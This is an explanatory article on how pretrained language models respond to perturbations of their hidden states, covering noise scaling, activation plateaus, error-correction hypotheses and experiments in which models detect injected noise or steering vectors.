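# Sensitivity of pretrained language models to perturbation of their hidden representations

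## What does it mean to perturb a language model's hidden states?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could fill a given place in a text. The network computes these probabilities from the input text through a series of intermediate vectors, called hidden states. A perturbation is a change to one or more of these vectors while the model runs, and the model's sensitivity is how much its output changes as a result. Researchers perturb hidden states to find out which parts of a network matter for a prediction, to make generated text more varied, or to push the text towards some attribute such as a positive tone. Storing the vectors with fewer digits to save memory also perturbs them.

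A claim that one model is more sensitive than another is incomplete unless it specifies the kind of perturbation, its size, where in the model it is applied, and which output is measured.

### From text to probabilities

Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) divides a transformer into an input encoding, a stack of layers and an output head. The input encoding cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector called its embedding. The vector has a fixed number of entries, 512 in the original transformer of 2017 and often 4,096 or more today.

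Each layer then updates every token's vector in two steps. Attention computes, for each token, a weighted sum of information from other tokens, with larger weights on the ones that match it better. In the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention is what lets information about the chicken reach the vector for "it". A small feedforward network, usually abbreviated to MLP, then processes each token separately. Both steps add their result to the existing vector *h* and leave the old value in the sum:

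*h* ← *h* + Attention(Norm(*h*)), and then *h* ← *h* + MLP(Norm(*h*))

This running sum is the token's residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) sets out this view of the transformer. Anything an experimenter adds to the stream stays in the sum and goes into every later layer, unless some layer adds something that cancels it.

"Norm" stands for normalisation, which rescales a token's vector to a standard size before attention or the MLP uses it. If an experimenter doubles the length of a hidden state, the next attention step receives the same input as before. But that step's output then has less relative weight, because it is added to a vector twice as long. After the last layer, the output head multiplies the final vector by an "unembedding" matrix to get one score (a logit) per token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function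 converts these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

GPT-2, Llama and most other models that write text use causal attention. A mask sets the weight on all later tokens to zero, so each vector depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. Training teaches these autoregressive models to predict the next token. To generate text, the program draws a token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). BERT has no such mask, so its attention is bidirectional, and it learns to predict tokens removed from the text using the words on both sides. People mostly use BERT's vectors as input to classifiers rather than to write text, but diffusion language models do write with bidirectional attention, filling in masked tokens over several rounds.

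A perturbation spreads differently in causal and bidirectional models. In a causal model, a change at the tenth token can affect the eleventh and later tokens, but not the first nine. In a bidirectional model, it can affect every token in the text at the next attention step. A causal model can also spread the perturbation through the text it generates. If the altered probabilities lead to a different choice of token, that token becomes part of the input for the rest of the text and can affect it even without the original noise.

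### Six kinds of change

The simplest perturbation is Gaussian noise, which adds to each entry of the vector an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The noise is equally likely to point in any direction. Dropout instead sets randomly chosen entries to zero. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) zeroed each entry with probability *p* and divided the remaining entries by 1 − *p*, which leaves the expected value of every entry unchanged. Dropout began as a training technique, and many recent models are trained without it.

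An experimenter can also choose the direction. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) uses the rule *h* ← *h* + α*r***v**, where **v** is a unit vector, *r* is the typical length of a hidden state at that layer and α sets the strength. When **v** represents a concept, this is called steering. Adding a vector generally changes both the length and the direction of the state, whereas rotating the state by an angle θ changes only its direction: *h*′ = cos θ · *h* + sin θ · |*h*| · **u**, where **u** is a unit vector at right angles to *h*. Rotation therefore helps show whether an effect comes from the change in direction or the change in length.

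Skipping a layer means passing the hidden state on unchanged, as Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) did in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* This removes the layer's contribution, so the size of the perturbation varies by layer. In Llama 3.1 70B, they found that contributions, relative to the residual stream, held steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again only in the last few layers. Skipping an early layer is therefore a larger perturbation than skipping most late layers, regardless of what those layers do.

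Quantisation rounds each entry of the hidden state to one of a small set of values, such as sixteen values for four bits. If neighbouring values are Δ apart, the error is at most Δ/2 and typically about 0.29Δ. The error is a fixed function of the hidden state, so the same text yields the same error every time, although people often treat it as noise.

None of these perturbations changes the input text. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) changed the text with typos, altered words and scrambled order, then traced the effects through the hidden states of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models. Text edits shift hidden states only to states that some text produces, whereas noise may well produce states that no text would. An edit can also change the right answer. A model that responds to the removal of the word "not" is working properly, so that response shouldn't count as fragility.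 Changes to the weights differ from both because they persist and affect every token of every input. Both weights and hidden states can be rounded, but a model's tolerance of rounded weights doesn't directly measure its tolerance of rounded hidden states.

### Where the change enters, and at which tokens

Khalid, Shapsough and Zualkernan (2026), in *Noise Steering for Controlled Text Generation*, compared adding noise at several points in five small models that wrote Arabic stories for children's reading tests. Embedding noise enters before the first layer, so every layer processes it. Attention-output noise enters after attention has combined information from other tokens but before the MLP processes the result. They call this "attention-logit noise", although their formula adds it to the attention output, not to the attention scores. Residual-stream noise enters after a layer has completed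 both steps.

They perturbed only the tokens that the model was generating, to keep the instructions in the prompt intact. They also gradually reduced the noise from full strength at the first generated token to zero at a fixed later point. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026), which concerns models that run the same layers several times, adds noise at every prompt position and none at the generated tokens. The results of these two designs are not interchangeable, because noise in the prompt can corrupt the task, while noise in the generated tokens disturbs how the model continues after processing the task without noise.

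The effect of a perturbation also depends on how often it is applied. In *Rectified Looped Transformer* (2026), one test adds noise once, at the input, and another adds fresh noise at every pass through the layers, including the last. A network that shrinks errors can reduce the noise in the first test, but in the second it can't reduce the final noise, which is added after all the layers have run.

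The same perturbation can seem more or less important depending on where one measures its effect. Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen position and measured the effect only at later positions. Skipping layers in the second half of the network made hardly any difference there, yet these layers mattered about as much as the early ones for predicting the current token.

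### How large is a perturbation?

The standard deviation of added noise is meaningful only relative to the size of the activations it perturbs. Fornasiere and colleagues added noise to the attention and MLP outputs at every layer of eight models, for the tokens of one sentence, and looked for the largest standard deviation at which each model still answered an easy comprehension question correctly at least 95% of the time. The limit was 0.004 for Mistral-Small-24B and 0.27 for Seed-OSS-36B, nearly seventy times as much. Seed-OSS-36B may simply have larger activations, so this ratio doesn't show that it is seventy times as robust.

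The usual remedy is to compare the noise with the root mean square (RMS) of the hidden state, which is the typical size of its entries:

RMS(*h*) = √((*h*₁² + *h*₂² + … + *h*_d²) / *d*)

The length of the state vector is √*d* times its RMS. The relative noise size is σ divided by this RMS. In thousands of dimensions, that is very nearly the length of the noise divided by the length of the state.

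Dropout offers a rough check on the seventyfold gap in σ, because its error scales with the hidden vector. The error's size relative to the vector is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which equals 1 when *p* is one half. The highest dropout rates that the eight models tolerated ran from 0.46 to 0.86, which correspond to relative errors of about 0.9 to 2.5, less than a threefold difference. Most of the gap in σ therefore probably reflects differences in the scale of the models' hidden states rather than in their robustness.

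Studies apply the correction in different ways. *Rectified Looped Transformer* scales the noise to each token's own RMS. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* fixes the ratio of lengths over the whole prompt, so tokens with short vectors get relatively more noise. Khalid and colleagues measured the RMS at nearly every layer during generation, took the median across layers and multiplied it by 0.175 to get a single σ for the model.

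Suppose a hidden state has 4,096 entries and an RMS of 1, so its length is √4,096 = 64. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.175 has a length of about 0.175 × 64 = 11.2. In so many dimensions, a random vector is almost exactly at right angles to any given vector, so the hidden state and the noise form the two shorter sides of a right triangle. The perturbed state has length √(64² + 11.2²) ≈ 65 and has turned by about 10 degrees, the angle whose tangent is 0.175. Noise at this scale is in effect a small rotation in a random direction, and the rotation matters more than the change in length because normalisation discards length. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) also supports this emphasis on direction, since it found that across seven models the lengths of hidden states clustered tightly and most of the variation between them was in direction.

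Suppose an experimenter adds independent noise of this size at each of 30 layers, and nothing damps or amplifies it. Independent random vectors are also nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths add, and the total noise has length √30 × 11.2 ≈ 61. That is almost as long as the state itself, and it turns the state by about 44 degrees. If the experimenter added the same vector at every layer instead, the lengths would add directly, to 336, and a vector perpendicular to the state would turn it by 79 degrees. A fixed direction therefore accumulates much faster than independent noise of the same size per layer.

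Real networks depart from this arithmetic, partly because the residual stream grows with depth. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives the simplest reason, which is the same square-root rule. If each of *L* layers adds an independent vector of length one, the sum has length √*L*. Csordás and colleagues measured rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B. Using a single σ for all layers therefore perturbs early layers more, relative to their size, than later ones. If the RMS rises from 0.25 to 4 around a median of 1, a nominal perturbation of 0.175 is 0.7 times the RMS at the first layer and 0.04 times at the last.

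Later layers also compute on the perturbed state and can shrink or magnify the error. The output may barely change while the perturbation is small, and the range where this holds is known as an activation plateau. When attention averages over several tokens, it partly cancels noise that is independent across tokens.

Measuring noise relative to the overall RMS can understate its effect on the entries that vary with the text. In some networks a few entries, known as massive activations, are so large that they dominate the length of the vector, while staying roughly constant whatever the text. Suppose one of the 4,096 entries is 55 and the others have an RMS of 0.5. The overall RMS is still about 1, and noise of 0.175 still turns the whole vector by 10 degrees. But for the 4,095 entries that vary with the text, the relative noise size is 0.35, and the noise turns that part of the vector by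 about 19 degrees.

### Measuring the effect

The most direct measure of a perturbation's effect compares the next-token probabilities with and without it. If *p*(*w*) is the original probability of token *w* and *q*(*w*) the perturbed one, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the sum over the vocabulary of *p*(*w*) · log(*p*(*w*)/*q*(*w*)). It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, "So long and thanks for" continues with "all" at probability 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. If a perturbation swaps these two probabilities and leaves the rest alone, the divergence is only about 0.03 (with natural logarithms), but a program that always picks the most probable token will now write "the" instead of "all". Csordás and colleagues instead used the Euclidean distance between the two sets of probabilities because it made for clearer plots.

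Perplexity compares the model's predictions with a real text instead of with the unperturbed model's predictions. For a text of *n* tokens, it is (1/*P*)^(1/*n*), where *P* is the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. A perplexity of 20 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Perplexity depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the raw perplexities of models with different tokenizers are hard to compare. BERT poses another problem because it does not produce the left-to-right probabilities that are multiplied to get *P*. Perplexity can also stay level while the KL divergence rises, if the perturbation makes some tokens of the text less probable and others more probable.

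Task accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly, for example on MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 fields. It is easy to interpret but coarse, because it drops only when a wrong answer becomes more likely than the right one.

For longer generated texts, researchers use ratings by people or by another model. Khalid and colleagues had GPT-5.3 Chat score each story out of ten for readability, logic, grammar and linguistic quality, and averaged the four scores. They first shuffled together stories from different conditions so that the judge would not compare stories within a single condition. They warn that model judges tend to favour long texts and texts that resemble their own, and recommend ratings by Arabic literacy teachers as a check. Cruder rules can catch severely degraded text. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* counts an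 answer as broken if, among other things, more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats. Rating texts one at a time cannot show whether fifty stories all have the same plot, so studies of diversity need measures that compare texts with one another.

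## How far can hidden states be moved before the output changes?

When an experimenter perturbs a hidden state from real text, for example by rotating it through increasing angles, the output of a trained language model usually changes very little at first, then changes quickly once the perturbation is large enough. The initial range, where the output hardly changes, is called the activation plateau. Its width depends on where the perturbation is applied and, even more, on which output the experimenter measures.

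### The shape of the response

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and 768-entry hidden states. They gave the model ten-token passages of web text, took the last token's hidden state after the first layer, and rotated it step by step towards a randomly generated target without changing its length. At each step they ran the remaining layers and computed the KL divergence between the new next-token probabilities and the original ones. The divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees.

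Adding a perpendicular vector 0.84 times as long as the hidden state would turn the state by the same angle. Relative to the state, this vector is nearly five times as large as the noise Khalid and colleagues used for their stories, but it affects only one token at one layer.

The curve starts flat for any smooth network, because for small changes the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift in the logits. Heimersheim and Mendel made a more informative comparison. They repeated the rotation from artificial hidden states, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and the divergence rose immediately. They found the same contrast between real and artificial starting states when they measured the plain distance between late-layer hidden states, which involves no squaring.

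Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, moved between two real states instead. They took two texts that differ only in the last token, recorded that token's hidden state early in GPT-2 Large, and went from one state to the other in small steps, running the rest of the model each time. If A and B are the model's outputs for the two original texts and *x* is the output at some step, the relative distance is

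|*x* − A| / (|*x* − A| + |*x* − B|)

The curve runs from 0 at the first text to 1 at the second. For some pairs of texts it is S-shaped, staying near 0, jumping somewhere in the middle and then staying near 1. For others it is close to a straight line.

When the curves were S-shaped, their flat parts became flatter and the jump steeper as more layers separated the altered state from the measured one. Shinkle and Heimersheim also moved both states deeper into the network while keeping the number of layers between them fixed. The curves still bent, but early layers sharpened them more than late layers did.

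A made-up rule shows how this can build up. Let *t* be the fraction of the way from A to B, and suppose each layer replaces *t* with 3*t*² − 2*t*³. This leaves 0, ½ and 1 unchanged and moves every other value towards the nearer end. A state that starts a fifth of the way along moves to 0.10 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 0.003 after three. Around the midpoint, each layer stretches small distances by a factor of 1.5, so ten layers stretch them by about 58. The stack as a whole acts almost like a switch, even though no single layer has a sharp threshold. GPT-2 Large behaves in a broadly similar way, since the evenly spaced steps bunched up around the two original texts as they passed through the layers.

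### Stable regions between prompts

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) examined whether the plateaus around individual states are small and isolated or parts of something larger. They used Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They replaced the last token's hidden state after the first layer with a mixture of the states A and B from two prompts, A + α(B − A), for 50 values of α from 0 to 1, and measured how far the final hidden state moved from its original value.

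Janiak and colleagues moved the hidden state step by step from one prompt's to another's. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the output stayed close to the first prompt's output, then jumped and settled near the second's. Between two prompts about a dusty book that released "a cloud of mist" or "a cloud of dust", the output changed almost linearly. They concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which the output varies little, and that similar prompts tend to share one. They divided each curve of output change by its own end-to-end distance, so a straight line may describe two prompts whose outputs hardly differ.

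A further test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books. The typical curve was close to straight in randomly initialised models, became steeper during training, and was steeper in larger models. The steepening levelled off earlier in the one-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the seven-billion-parameter one. Steeper average curves could mean that the boundaries are sharper, or just that more pairs of passages have a boundary between them. Two-dimensional maps of the seven-billion-parameter model's hidden states show the boundaries themselves sharpening, and a few suggest that some regions split during training.

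The evidence that the regions follow meaning is weaker. In the smallest Qwen2 model, the pairs with the most gradual curves consistently ended in the same token, even when they had nothing else in common, as with "how much I am in the" and "And when the". The pairs with the sharpest jumps ended in different tokens. After a single layer, the last token's state has been through only one attention step, so these regions may reflect the current token as much as the meaning of the passage.

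Janiak and colleagues saw similar curves in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, later used rotations instead of mixtures and found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. Gemma is therefore probably not an exception, but the difference in methods leaves some doubt.

### Why is the output flat?

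Heimersheim and Mendel ran their experiments to test an idea about error correction. Many researchers think that a language model represents far more concepts than its hidden states have dimensions, a scheme known as superposition. Each concept has its own direction, and these directions overlap slightly because there isn't room for all of them to be at right angles. An active concept then produces small false readings for many others. A network that computes with these readings has to suppress the false ones or they will build up, which it could do by ignoring any reading below a threshold.

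Random noise would also mostly fall below the threshold. In 768 dimensions, a random direction has a component of about 1/√768, or 0.036, along any given feature direction. Rotating the state 40 degrees towards it adds only about 2% of the state's length to the component along a typical feature direction, while shrinking the original components by 23%. On this account, a perturbation aimed at a feature direction should leave the plateau after a smaller rotation (see the next section).

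Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on the post that the plateaus don't require superposition. A model that performs well has to give similar outputs for the many slightly different hidden states that similar texts produce, so its output should be flat around real states. Training gives no reason for the output to be flat around states unlike any that text produces. Heimersheim replied that this explains why a good model would be insensitive but not what mechanism makes it so, and that some kind of error correction is still needed. Both points seem right, so plateaus are evidence that later layers suppress perturbations but very weak evidence about why they do.

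There is better evidence about which part of the network produces the plateaus. Shinkle and Heimersheim froze the output of either the attention layers or the MLPs at its average over all the steps between the two texts. Freezing attention hardly changed the curves, while freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely. The MLPs were also most sensitive to their input exactly where the output jumped. Freezing the main nonlinear part of a network would naturally straighten the curve, but attention and normalisation are also nonlinear, and they did not produce a plateau on their own.

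Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for error correction more directly in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with seven or eight billion parameters. They passed circles of hidden states through a few layers and measured which parts of each circle the layers stretched. Real states lay in parts that the layers compressed relative to their surroundings, and the layers stretched the circles most about 90 degrees away. In circles through two real states, the layers usually stretched the space between the two, pushing them apart.

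Finlayson and colleagues also found that artificial states with realistic statistics lay in compressed stretches. This seems to conflict with the GPT-2 result, where such states had no plateau, although the models, layers and measures all differ. The artificial states lacked the barrier between one state and another. They also tended to shrink in length at many layers, whereas real states grow. After more layers their growth approached that of real states, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as the network moving them back into the region where real states lie. The growth rates suggest this but don't establish it, because a state could grow at a normal rate without regaining the right content.

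Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim acknowledge that plateaus may not be a sign of the kind of error correction that the theory of superposition requires. They could reflect robustness learned for other reasons, or a tendency to return any state to the narrow set of states that real text produces. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani and colleagues (2024) built artificial states from features that a separate network had extracted from GPT-2, and these did not have plateaus like those of real states. If any plausible combination of features produced a plateau, the artificial states should have had one. The extracted features may not be the ones GPT-2 uses, or real states may have further structure.

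Normalisation offers a simpler explanation. Each layer rescales its input, and the residual stream grows with depth, so an early perturbation might just become a smaller and smaller part of the total. Three results count against this as the main cause:

- Untrained models also have normalisation layers, and Janiak and colleagues found no stable regions in them.
- When Heimersheim and Mendel perturbed the twelfth layer instead of the second, the difference between real and artificial states vanished. If the final normalisation and the softmax produced the plateau, it should have remained.
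- Shinkle and Heimersheim repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-2 Large from which other researchers had removed the normalisation, and got almost identical curves.

The version without normalisation was made by further training an ordinary GPT-2, so its MLPs may have learned a function that normalisation used to perform. A model trained without normalisation from the start would give a cleaner test.

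### The same noise, two questions

In all of these experiments, the output was the continuation of an ordinary text. Fornasiere and colleagues instead tested whether a model can answer a question about the perturbation. They applied dropout or Gaussian noise at every layer to the tokens of one of two sentences in a prompt, then asked the model which sentence was perturbed. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. With enough noise, all eight models were correct at least about 80% of the time, and most reached 100%.

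A model might get this right without responding to the question if noise simply made it more likely to name the noisy sentence. The comprehension test mentioned in the previous section controls for that. Given one sentence about animals and one about cities, for example, the model had to identify the one about animals while one of the two carried noise. A model that always named the noisy sentence would be right only half the time, but every model stayed at 95% accuracy or above until the noise passed some limit.

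The two tests give each model a lower and an upper threshold. The lower threshold is the strongest perturbation tested at which the model still couldn't locate the noise, and the upper threshold is the strongest at which it still passed the comprehension test.

| Model | Dropout rate, lower | Dropout rate, upper | Relative dropout error at upper threshold | Noise σ, lower | Noise σ, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
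| Gemma4-31B | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1.46 | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26 | 0.66 | 1.39 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.08 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.012 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.009 | 0.04 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0.36 | 0.86 | 2.48 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

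Every model can locate both kinds of perturbation at strengths too low to visibly harm its comprehension. How far a hidden state can move before the output changes therefore depends on which question the model is answering. For Qwen3-32B, noise with σ a little above 0.10 starts to change its answers about where the noise is, but it takes more than twice as much to disturb its answers to comprehension questions. The comprehension questions were very easy and accuracy is a coarse measure, so the underlying probabilities may well have shifted long before accuracy fell.

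Fornasiere and colleagues checked several other ways the result could be an artefact. In most models, the second sentence became more probable when perturbed, which counts against the explanation that perturbation makes a sentence less probable and the models choose the less probable one. The result also persisted without the announcement that some sentences would be perturbed. Most models reached 90% accuracy even when the sentence was three tokens long.

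Restricting the perturbation to the first third of the layers gave slightly better accuracy than perturbing all of them. Even if later layers erase early noise, attention can copy a trace of it to later tokens before the MLPs smooth it out. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found a similar effect in Llama 3.1 8B when they added a concept vector to one of five sentences at layer 2. In every trial, each of the 32 attention heads (the units that compute attention in parallel) at layer 3 increased its weight most on the altered sentence. The perturbation itself faded from the residual stream over the following layers. The plateau experiments on GPT-2 perturbed only the last token, so there were no later tokens to carry a trace.

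When given a single sentence and asked whether a perturbation had been applied, most models answered "yes" more often as the noise grew. Without noise, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the upper thresholds, most answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for Gaussian noise. Llama, Gemma and Olmo did less well.

Telling dropout from Gaussian noise was much harder. Only Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B became more accurate on both as the perturbations grew stronger, though most of the others improved after a few labelled examples.

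### How much of the gap is scale?

There is a 67-fold gap in σ between Mistral-Small-24B and Seed-OSS-36B. The dropout thresholds can help to determine how much of this gap comes from the scale of their hidden states and how much from robustness, because dropout's error scales with the vector it perturbs.

The size of that error follows from what happens to a single entry *x*. Dropout turns it into 0 with probability *p*, which is an error of −*x*. Otherwise it turns it into *x*/(1 − *p*), which is an error of *xp*/(1 − *p*). The expected squared error is

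*p* · *x*² + (1 − *p*) · *x*²*p*²/(1 − *p*)² = *x*² · *p*/(1 − *p*)

Summed over all entries, the expected squared error is the squared length of the vector times *p*/(1 − *p*), so the relative size of the error is √(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This is 1.04 at *p* = 0.52 and 2.48 at *p* = 0.86. Models can therefore answer easy questions about a sentence when the error in every attention and MLP output is at least as large as the output itself.

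By this measure, Seed-OSS tolerates about 2.4 times as much perturbation as Mistral-Small. If the same ratio held for Gaussian noise, the remaining factor of 67.5/2.4, or about 28, would come from Seed-OSS's larger attention and MLP outputs. Their size would then account for about four-fifths of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

The lower thresholds allow a rough check of the conversion. If σ and the dropout error differ only by a constant factor within each model, the ratio of upper to lower threshold should be the same for both measures. The ratios for σ and the dropout error are 2.2 and 2.3 for Qwen3-32B, and 3.3 and 3.7 for Llama. They differ most for Qwen3.8-27B, at 4.4 and 9.4. So the conversion can be wrong by a factor of about two, which is far too little to account for a factor of 28 but enough to cast doubt on the order of the models in between, and perhaps on whether Seed-OSS is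 really 2.4 times as tolerant.

Part of the mismatch is expected, because dropout makes larger errors in larger entries and none in entries that are zero, while Gaussian noise has the same scale for every entry. Gaussian noise with a fixed σ also overwhelms layers with small outputs and barely affects layers with large ones, whereas a fixed dropout rate produces the same relative error at every layer.

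Other studies find differences in scale large enough to make the estimate plausible. In experiments on moral reasoning, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) adds a vector of length 60 to the hidden states of a Qwen model and one of length 2 to those of a Llama model, with the same kind of effect. The Qwen states had a length of about 430 at the layer where the vector was added, so the vector was 14% as long as the states, and the Llama vector was chosen to match this proportion.

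Models still differ in robustness after correcting for scale. *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels* (2026) sets the noise relative to the norm of each model's residual stream, but the StarCoder and Pythia models, whose hidden states have large norms, were less robust than OpenLLaMA, whose hidden states have the smallest. Massive activations, the few very large entries that dominate the norm of some vectors, could produce this pattern. A direct answer for the eight models would require measuring the RMS of their attention and MLP outputs at each layer.

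### Is it introspection?

Earlier experiments by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic suggested that some models can detect and name concepts that researchers inject into their hidden states, an ability Lindsey called introspective awareness. This ability is hard to test with concept vectors, because a vector for "dust" also makes the model more likely to write about dust. Fornasiere and colleagues used random noise because it has no meaning that could influence the answer.

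Yes-or-no questions are also a weak test because an injection can push the model towards "yes" even when the question is unrelated to it. Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it had detected an injected thought, and counted an answer as correct if the injection moved it towards "yes". By this standard the model scored up to 97.3%. But the same injections also moved it towards "yes" on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" rose by 3.19 for the question about the injection and by 3.22 for the factual questions. Before the injection, the model favoured "no" by 3.96, so on average it still favoured "no" afterwards.

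This objection mostly doesn't apply to the noise experiments. Fornasiere and colleagues also asked questions such as whether the sentence was in French, and no model said "yes" to these more than 17.1% of the time at any strength in its range. The objection applies even less when the model has to locate a perturbation, because a general push towards "yes" can't favour one sentence over another. Hahami and colleagues found that Llama could identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time when the injection was in the first few layers. From about layer 11 onwards, accuracy was no better than chance.

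It is unclear how much a model shows by correctly locating a perturbation. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* reports that a linear classifier could use the hidden state at the position where OLMo 3 32B was about to answer to identify which of nine sentences had been altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the classifier was right 98.3% of the time, while the model was at chance. Even before training, the classifier reached 37.2%, against 11.3% with shuffled labels. The injected vectors were large, four times as long as a typical hidden state. Still, if attention with random weights leaves a readable trace at later tokens, a model can learn to locate perturbations without any general ability to inspect its own computation.

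Fornasiere and colleagues tested ten checkpoints from the main pretraining run of Olmo3.1-32B. Accuracy at locating noise stayed around chance for most of the run and rose only in the last few checkpoints, although the model could answer the comprehension questions much earlier. The finished base model, before any training to follow instructions, located noise at above-chance accuracy, and every later version exceeded 95%.

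Olmo's answers about whether there was a perturbation developed differently over training. The base model answered at chance. After fine-tuning on example answers, the model said "yes" more often as the noise grew. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour some answers over others, then made "yes" less frequent. It had a similar effect on questions with no right answer, such as whether an unseen coin had landed on heads, so it seems to have taught Olmo to say "no" when in doubt. It did not reduce Olmo's ability to locate the noise.

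Locating noise counts as introspection if the term means that a model's answer depends on its internal state in a way that the text alone can't explain. If introspection instead means that a model can examine and describe its own reasoning, these experiments provide hardly any evidence for it. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that a simple classifier should be able to tell dropout from noise, but they find it puzzling that two Qwen models connect the difference to the right words without any examples.

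Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, traced part of the mechanism in three model families. A small group of attention heads in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change, and another group in a later layer helps select the position it names. Intervening on the first group could suppress the report even when the later heads still supplied the location. A model that reports no change may therefore still carry a clear trace of the perturbation, so the lack of a report is poor evidence that the perturbation had no effect.

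## Does the direction of a perturbation matter?

Two perturbations of equal length can affect a model's output very differently. A perturbation along a direction that the later layers use generally changes the output more than random noise of the same length. How much more depends on the kind of random noise used, and one well-known anomaly mostly disappeared when researchers changed the comparison.

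### How much noise lands on one direction?

The squared length of Gaussian noise is spread about equally over all the dimensions of the hidden state. With 4,096 dimensions, the noise's component along any one direction is typically √(1/4,096) = 1/64 of its length, so a push of the same length aimed along that direction moves the state about 64 times as far along it. In the earlier example of a state of length 64, noise of length 11.2 moves the state only about 0.175 along any one feature direction, while a directed push of the same length moves it the full 11.2.

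This doesn't mean that the output responds 64 times as strongly, because the output depends on many directions and the noise has a component along all of them. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the output as a linear function of the perturbation and estimates that about 86 to 94% of a random perturbation's squared length lies in directions that don't affect the output. The remaining 6 to 14% corresponds to a vector 25 to 37% as long as the original noise, which is still substantial. This part of the noise shifts the probabilities of different tokens in unrelated ways, whereas a steering vector shifts them consistently towards one trait.

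Random directions are not a neutral control. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that models adopt, tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, using strengths typical of real features at their peak. Depending on the layer, 40 to 72% visibly changed the text. None of the random directions brought out the assistant persona, but some feature directions did.

Zou and colleagues found a sharper contrast when they replaced their concept vectors with random vectors of the same length. The models correctly identified where the random vector was in only 0.84% of trials for Qwen, 6.71% for Llama and none for Gemma, and they reported a change no more often than when there was none. The models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could locate random noise, but they only had to choose between two sentences, and a forced choice can reveal an effect that is too weak to prompt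 a report. Zou and colleagues instead added a single vector and relied on the model to report it.

### Do models treat feature directions differently?

If a network suppresses small false readings while preserving real ones, as the theory of superposition requires, it should react sooner to a push along one feature direction than to an equal push spread over several. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim call this feature-specific error correction. Their main experiment, on Gemma-2-9B, had four steps:

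1. They ran the model on 30 five-token passages of web text, which they call anchors, and took the last token's hidden state at layer 2.
2. They rotated this state towards a chosen direction without changing its length, and measured how far the hidden state at the second-to-last layer moved from its original value. They took the median over the 30 anchors.
3. They recorded the plateau-breaking angle, at which this median first passed a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold was half the largest response that the less responsive direction could produce.
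4. They repeated the measurement for mixtures of the two directions, in proportions ranging from all of one to all of the other.

Their best candidates for feature directions were contrastive directions. To get one for gender, for example, they averaged the hidden states of sentences such as "He ran home" and subtracted the average for matched sentences such as "She ran home". They built 33 of these directions, 14 for concepts such as wealth and tense, ten for natural languages and nine for programming languages. When they rotated the state 30 degrees towards poverty, the model continued "The other day I met someone who" with a story about a person too poor to buy food.

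Suppose that direction 1 alone breaks the plateau at a push of size *s*₁ and direction 2 alone at *s*₂, where the size of a push is the sine of the rotation angle. A mixture has a component *x* along direction 1 and *y* along direction 2. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the points at which the mixtures broke the plateau with a curve called a superellipse:

(*x*/*s*₁)^*p* + (*y*/*s*₂)^*p* = 1

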